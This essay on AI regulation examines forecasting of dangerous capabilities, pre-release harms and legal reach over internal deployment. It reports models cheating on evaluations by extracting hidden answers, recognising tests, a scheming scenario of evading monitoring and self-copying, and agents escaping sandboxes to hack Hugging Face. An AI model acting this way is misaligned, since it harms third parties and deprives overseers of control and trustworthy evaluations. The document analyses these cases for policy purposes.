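A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They worry more that small companies will eventually build very dangerous models. Such a company could use better algorithms to train one for far less than $1 billion, and the company would have no duties before training or at release. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure,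 because strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

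## Whether capability can be known before training ends

The timing argument against capability limits depends on the claim that nobody can know what a model can do until training ends. This could mean three things, and the evidence on each is quite different. People might be unable to forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They might be able to forecast the loss but not a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Or they might be unable to measure that ability in a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

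### Forecasting the loss

Researchers often describe how loss falls with training compute using this formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss of a model trained with C operations, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, at a rate determined by α. A developer estimates E, A and α from small training runs, then uses them to forecast the loss of a large one.

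Suppose three small models have losses of 1.60 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.30 at 10²¹ and 1.09 at 10²². The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 70% as much. If each further tenfold increase brings 70% of the previous improvement, the loss will be about 0.72 at 10²⁶ FLOP and will never fall below 0.60. The exponent α here is about 0.155, close to the 0.154 that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives for avoidable loss in its survey of earlier work.

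Small errors matter a lot when extrapolating this far. If the third loss were 1.10 instead of 1.09, the same calculation would give 0.78 at 10²⁶ FLOP, a difference of 0.06. That is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's model that solved open mathematics problems and the future models whose abilities Pachocki says he can't predict. A developer therefore needs careful measurements and more than three runs.

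OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that this can work in practice. According to the report, the company fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it.

A regulator could repeat such a calculation before a large run starts, but only if the developer shared the results of its small runs. The small models also have to use the same methods as the large one. The forecast covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning will add.

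### Forecasting a particular ability

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training finished, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

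This method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, but regulators often worry about abilities that no smaller model has shown. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They gathered published results for five families of models and plotted test scores against training compute. On some tests, scores stayed close to random guessing across a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

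On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Model families also needed different amounts of compute to gain the same ability. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to begin doing simple arithmetic.

People can easily misread a model's failure on a test. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later succeeded without the major design changes they had suggested. Before then, nobody could tell from the scores whether the ability needed a different kind of model or just a bigger one.

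Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these sudden jumps in measured capability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

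"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and four models from the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on longer answers jumped as the models got bigger. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With enough test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

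Gradual improvement in individual skills can make capabilities easier to forecast, although it can still produce dangerous jumps. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 36% of the time. The danger would seem sudden to someone who tested only for complete attacks, but scoring the individual steps could help predict it. However, the tester would have to know the steps in advance, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps aren't.

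Smoother scoring doesn't always help, either. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of their tests improved while accuracy was still close to chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the "mirage" paper, identified one reason in a study of five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the probability that models gave to the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when the researchers compared that probability only with those of the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

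A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Moving to a larger model might raise the probability of the correct option from 20% to 30%, but raise that of a tempting wrong option from 15% to 35%. The larger model would then get wrong a question the smaller one got right, despite assigning the correct answer a higher probability. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast both probabilities.

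Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success by starting from models' existing scores. They collected scores on standard tests for 77 models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The most important was roughly a measure of general ability, and the other two emphasised reasoning and programming. They usually fitted curves to the 47 models trained with the least compute, then used those curves to forecast how the other 30 would do.

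Ruan and colleagues accurately forecast performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their forecasts also held for larger models released after publication. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

But these forecasts require the model's own scores on other tests, so a model or a checkpoint has to exist. To use the method on a planned model, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute. Such predictions work fairly well within a model family, but families differ a lot in how much ability they get from the same compute. The method seems more useful during training, when testers could give a checkpoint quick, harmless tests and estimate how it would do on a dangerous task that is slow to test directly.

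Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Of the 46 tasks they checked from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The set-up also mattered, since scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study and went up and down in another.

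The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. In one comparison by Lourie and colleagues, the training data that looked better when they measured loss on web text looked worse when they measured it on computer code. A legal limit based on perplexity measured with one company's code could have the same problem.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, so it isn't the chance of correctly forecasting a frontier model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might make more of those tasks predictable. In one case, there seemed to be no trend because the models' losses were too similar. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which loss corresponded well to ability across different model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. A developer that changed its data, for instance to improve programming,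 could no longer rely on that relationship.

There may also be no trend in performance to extrapolate until loss is low enough. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks begins to improve only after loss falls below a threshold. They warn that trends in existing models may not continue in larger ones.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, puzzles and short programming tasks. Researchers have begun to forecast more worrying capabilities, but this work is at an early stage.

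*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents forecasts of when an ability will appear in an individual training run, with error ranges and a measured false-alarm rate. The forecasts use a warning sign inside the model instead of its loss, which can fall smoothly even when an ability appears suddenly. So far the language-model result covers only induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and not much more complex abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

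Comparisons with earlier runs might also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different training runs, although some runs differ substantially. It also reports that sudden transitions can't be predicted by the kind of extrapolation that works for loss.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict, before fine-tuning, whether the training data will make a model misbehave, so that developers can change the data before they create a bad model. One of its methods uses the results of training weaker models on the same data. However, leading language models weren't naturally good at these forecasts, and the forecasts concern how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

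*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to what a regulator would need. Researchers can measure harmful uplift by comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model, but a large study can take months. The paper proposes estimating uplift from public tests:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift on a harmful task, each B is the model's score on a public test, and each β is a weight estimated from studies of older models. The weights for biology could differ from those for hacking. The proposal is sensible but requires enough human studies to estimate the weights. A new model might also help people in a way no older model did.

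A later test supported a less formal forecast by METR, the non-profit evaluator. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automating AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a small, low-risk improvement in line with the trend. METR also believed that OpenAI had made no changes critical to these risks in the model's design or training incentives. A forecast like this is therefore most reliable when the next model is much like the last one.

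### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

Testers who have a checkpoint don't have to forecast everything from smaller models, but they still have to estimate how much the model will improve before it is finished.

The remaining pre-training may be the smaller part of this problem. Halfway through pre-training, the rest of the run will only double the compute. In the invented example with losses of 1.60, 1.30 and 1.09, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss. (The true improvement could be larger, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, which lowers the loss further.)

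Improvements that developers make after pre-training can matter more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses these improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60% on a test when it can use a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need to be trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to get the same score, the gain is 5.

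Most of the techniques they studied had a gain of more than 5 on some tests, and several had more than 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on some tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | About 10 times higher |
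| Using a model as an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | More than 26 | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A 5- to 20-fold gain therefore equals roughly one to two years of that growth, at least on the tests where the technique helps.

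These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one. Gains also vary by task. A calculator, for example, helps much more with arithmetic than with most other tasks. Nobody knew how much several techniques would add together. Some of the techniques are now standard, so a good test in 2026 should already include them.

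Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. One of Epoch AI's examples is DeepSeek's R1-Zero from early 2025, which reinforcement learning made far better at competition mathematics than its base model. Anyone who had tested only the base model would have badly underestimated the final one.

Some gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger ones with school mathematics. Such a forecast requires a technique that people have already tried. Because testers can't measure the effect of a technique that nobody has invented, Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", like the margin below the dangerous score in a checkpoint rule. Their estimates suggest that the buffer would need to be quite wide.

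Testers may also fail to find everything a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. They describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, with almost no information about how the company built it. At the highest, they can examine the model's internals and have comprehensive information about it. A regulator that relied on the lowest level could easily underestimate a model because the tests were poor.

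Even developers with full access to a model can be uncertain about what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some haven't been able to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their own models. It describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as "not fully mature".

### When a model cheats or recognises a test

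METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the uncertainty can be even after training. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

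| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper end of that range is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

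If a law set the limit at 50 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two, so the law would have to specify how to treat cheating as well as the number of hours. The best treatment might depend on the danger. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which matters if the concern is automated AI research, but getting into the hidden files is evidence that it can hack.

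METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. So METR used a trend from earlier models to help interpret its test of a finished model, even though tests are supposed to be more reliable than trends.

Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about METR's test environment. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which might lead the tester to underestimate it. Better elicitation reduces some errors, but it may not help if the model is trying to hide its abilities.

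METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says an evaluator would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether they had.

The same difficulty affects a result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI placed decoy targets in a simulated hacking test to see whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have been better at respecting limits or better at spotting decoys, and the result alone doesn't show which.

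### From suspicion to confirmation in Astra

Astra also shows that confirming a dangerous ability can take weeks. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The evidence came from expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead dates the finding to 7 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement.

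OpenAI's threshold is very high. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have contained relevant material, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

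In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. These attacks are much stronger evidence of capability than a perfect test score, because a model can't have memorised an attack that used previously unknown flaws.

A regulator who needed proof of the danger before restricting the model would probably have had to wait until 1 September. The regulator could have acted on 7 August if the law only required that the danger couldn't be ruled out. OpenAI followed the second standard under its own rules, tightening security and pausing some work on Astra while it gathered more evidence.

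Even on 7 August, a version of Astra could already do these things. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including Sol, at the lower High level. So a rule based on the previous model would have required only the safeguards for High when Astra's training began, unless it also required those for the next level up.

### What a regulator could know at each point

The kind of evidence available changes during training, and so does the most likely mistake:

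| Point in the run | What a regulator could know | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | The expected pre-training loss, if the developer shares its smaller runs, and rough scores for some abilities that smaller models already show | Often small for loss but potentially large for a particular ability, especially if the developer changes its data or methods |
| Partway through | The current loss and some things the checkpoint can already do | Later training and tools may improve results as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, and sometimes more |
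| At the end | Whether the model succeeds at particular tasks with current tools | A poor test may miss an ability, and for Sol the treatment of cheating changed the estimate by a factor of about 24 |

Nobody can give a single error rate for forecasts of all dangerous abilities. A forecast of a slightly better programming assistant, based on several similar models, deserves much more trust than a forecast that a new kind of model won't be able to design a pathogen.

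Positive results are also stronger evidence than negative ones. A successful attack on a well-protected browser shows that a checkpoint can attack browsers, whatever happens in the rest of training. A failed attempt shows much less, because the tester may have used poor tools or the developer may be about to improve the model. Checkpoint tests can therefore give a regulator good reason to stop a run, but they are much worse at showing that continuing is safe.

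With errors this large, the effect of a limit depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that a dangerous ability exists, the critics are mostly right about the timing. If the developer must rule the ability out, the limit would also stop some harmless runs, and current forecasts aren't accurate enough for anyone to estimate how many.

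## Whether serious harm can arise before release

Tests of an unfinished model are unreliable, so a regulator might prefer to wait and test the finished model thoroughly before release. Waiting is safe only if no serious harm can occur in the meantime, and some models are never released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and think some may only ever be used there.

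### Two scenarios from Apollo Research

Stix and most of her co-authors work at Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors that OpenAI later hired. They describe two ways a company's own use of a model could cause a catastrophe.

In one scenario, the danger comes from the system itself. A company gives a highly advanced AI system the broad job of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more computing power and freedom. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews and staff who want to change its goals. Getting around these obstacles produces results that earn rewards, so collecting resources and avoiding oversight gradually become habits. The system hides this from the staff. By the time they notice, it may have made hidden copies of itself, tampered with the monitoring or sabotaged safety research, and it may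 be too entrenched for them to regain control.

Stix and colleagues call this behaviour scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. The scenario assumes that:

- at least some advanced systems will have goals their developers didn't intend;
- the company will give such a system wide access and let it work with less and less supervision;
- the system will be good enough at deception to get past the company's monitoring for a long time.

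The first assumption is reasonable because nobody has a robust way to prevent misalignment. Stix and colleagues also appeal to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers have seen incompetent scheming in controlled experiments. The third assumption is harder to assess, because a competent schemer would by definition be hard to detect.

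The other scenario could happen even if every system did exactly what its developers wanted. A company uses AI to speed up its research, puts the improved AI to work on the next version, and repeats the process. In an example from Stix and colleagues, AI raises the usual threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to ninefold. A year's progress then takes six months, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold one. (They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the pace. At triple the pace, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year.)

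Outsiders wouldn't see a huge new data centre, because the gains come from better software. If the company also kept its best models to itself, they couldn't judge its progress from its products. Its leaders might come to control abilities that now belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons. In the most extreme case, an executive and a few trusted researchers use the system to overthrow an elected government.

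This requires AI to speed up research a great deal, and the process to continue without running short of chips, data or ideas. The company must also be able to keep it secret. A coup requires more, including people who want to carry one out and a way to defeat the armed forces, perhaps by hacking automated military systems.

A release rule would catch neither scenario, and a compute threshold would miss any progress that came from software.

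### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 evidence on the first scenario comes mainly from models that escaped their test environments. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July left an unusually full record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their behaviour to training runs two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
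| 12 May | Training | One left a note asking others for a missing file, though many of these agents had no permission to communicate |
| 26 May | Training | One reached the internet without permission |
| 9 July | Testing | One gained a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI |
| From 11 July | Testing | They broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 to 19 July | Testing | They turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster |

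Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after a security alert, connected its agents to the break-in the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first described the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. It published its full account, including the events of May and June, on 26 August.

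The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It says the events didn't affect its own customers' data or its products. The damage was therefore limited, but the agents had administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and agents with a destructive aim could have used it to do much more damage.

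A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Some of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards in customers' versions.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced those safeguards because the test was meant to measure the models' maximum hacking ability. This complicates every kind of capability limit, because a regulator that demands a thorough test before release is also asking someone to run the model with its safeguards off when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is.

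OpenAI also had time to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled a related security incident didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

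Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches by their models during tests, and in September an OpenAI agent reached an outside service during a training run. That month OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it released six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. With four companies affected, it is hard to attribute the problem to one careless team. Fixing the evaluations wouldn't be enough, because the agent in the September case was still in training.

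### Faulty tests or misaligned models

There is a good case that the July incident was mostly a failure of ordinary engineering. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some took more risks the longer they worked. OpenAI could have removed the tasks that nobody knew how to solve, or trained its agents to stop and report failure.

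OpenAI could also have monitored its tests more closely. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, a duty to monitor tests as carefully as public use might have prevented most of the damage without limiting what any model could do.

But the test environment was already supposed to be highly isolated. The agents got out through a flaw in another company's software that nobody had known about and so nobody could have patched. OpenAI has since added more layers of protection, but how much protection a company needs depends on how good its models are at hacking. Security rules for training therefore don't remove the need to judge capability. Before testing a new model's hacking ability, a developer would have to assume that it might be very capable and contain it accordingly.

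The faulty test also doesn't explain what happened in May. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that the agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common as the run went on. Something like Apollo's scenario, in which a system learns to evade rules because evasion is rewarded, happened here in a real training run.

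Another part of the scenario happened in July, when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead.

The agents had no evident long-term plan, though, and they weren't very secretive. While trying to get answers to a test, they left readable messages and crashed a service. Many had already found the answer that OpenAI's scoring required but continued on the mistaken assumption that they needed more. Their attacks on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores. This behavior is far from that of a system that patiently hides its goals while taking over a company. But it gives little reassurance about more capable models, which might hide their goals better.

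Outsiders have checked only part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The evidence about training in May and June, which matters most for deciding whether a limit should begin before testing, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

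On this evidence, a rule that applies only from release comes too late to prevent unauthorised attacks on other companies. The most urgent remedy is probably binding rules on how developers contain and monitor models during training and testing. A strict enough ban on training models above a certain level of ability would also have prevented the break-in, but it would be a much more restrictive response to the damage seen so far. The case for such a ban depends on what a more capable model might do with the same access.

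### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The other Apollo scenario depends on whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development, which outsiders can't easily tell from published test scores. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show the effect.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing such evidence. It rated its AI research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated closely with staff in over 90% of the work. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

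These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. They also measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If a project takes 100 days and AI instantly does 26 days' worth of the work, the other 74 days remain, so the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also help people do the remaining work faster, but the index doesn't measure that speedup.

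Anthropic initially found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, but METR, an outside assessor, then came close to finding one. METR examined the company's data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

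METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of it came from using AI. The two findings are closer than they appear, because if AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, still less than double. At the top of METR's range, AI would have raised the pace to 2.6 times the old rate.

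The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than elsewhere, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's pace. The estimate could quickly become outdated if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

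So the central assumption of the second scenario has some support. The pace METR estimated is close to the one in Apollo's example, although METR measured benchmark scores and Apollo considered efficiency. But people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR's findings don't show that each improvement is making the next one come faster without limit.

The first scenario's assumption of wide internal access also looks more realistic. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and that month blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. This monitoring is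 much better than none, but it relies almost entirely on other AI systems to notice problems.

### What outsiders can see

Apollo's assumption of secrecy is partly right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR's data covered three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Because it included them, METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times the old pace given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

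Anthropic gave METR access, so the acceleration wasn't secret, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a real problem for public disclosure, but a much weaker reason to withhold the details from a regulator that could keep them confidential.

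An outside reviewer can find flaws in a company's risk assessment even without new data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

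Faster research leaves less time to respond to other dangers, though it isn't a harm in itself and nobody has traced any damage to it so far. If a company improves its models twice as fast, a six-month safety review spans as much progress as a year-long review used to. A release rule wouldn't help, because it doesn't restrict internal research.

A capability limit could apply earlier if the triggering capability were the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis. A regulator enforcing such a limit would need test scores from unreleased models, and METR had those scores only because Anthropic agreed to share them.

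## Whether the law can reach a developer's internal use

To examine a company's unreleased models without its consent, a regulator needs legal authority. Kwon and Casper looked for that authority in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, in California and New York law, and in a US Senate bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps:

- It is often unclear whether a law applies to internal use at all.
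- The laws mostly rely on assessments at set moments, although an internal system can change every day.
- Regulators don't know which internal systems exist, so they don't know what to ask about.

A hypothetical case shows how much these gaps matter. A company in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Dublin, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, above the compute threshold in all of these laws. The company will never release the model, but several hundred of its engineers use it every day to write training code for a successor that the company plans to sell.

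Google DeepMind has already done something similar with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. The company says the agent made its AI training more efficient, including the training of the models the agent runs on. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the most detailed study of how EU law treats such uses, discusses this example.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a model plus other components, such as a user interface. The Act applies to a company that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Suppose a company builds a coding assistant around its model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. It has probably put a system into service.

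But the duties to manage systemic risk apply to models, and for models the Act refers only to placing them on the market. So whether those duties cover internal use depends largely on whether a company can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone else.

Pistillo sees two ways to argue that the law can reach a developer's internal use. The Act's definition covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and the EU's regulation on deforestation uses the same phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

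He finds the other argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much research without tools, permissions and access to code, so almost any useful internal model will be part of a system.

Under the same recital, the duties for models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect anyone's rights. The invented company could point out that no customer touches its model, but the model writes code for a product the company plans to sell, which looks fairly essential. Models with systemic risk, according to the recital, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the law presumes that a model of this size has systemic risk. This language helps a regulator but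 isn't conclusive, because a recital can guide a court's reading of an article but can't override it.

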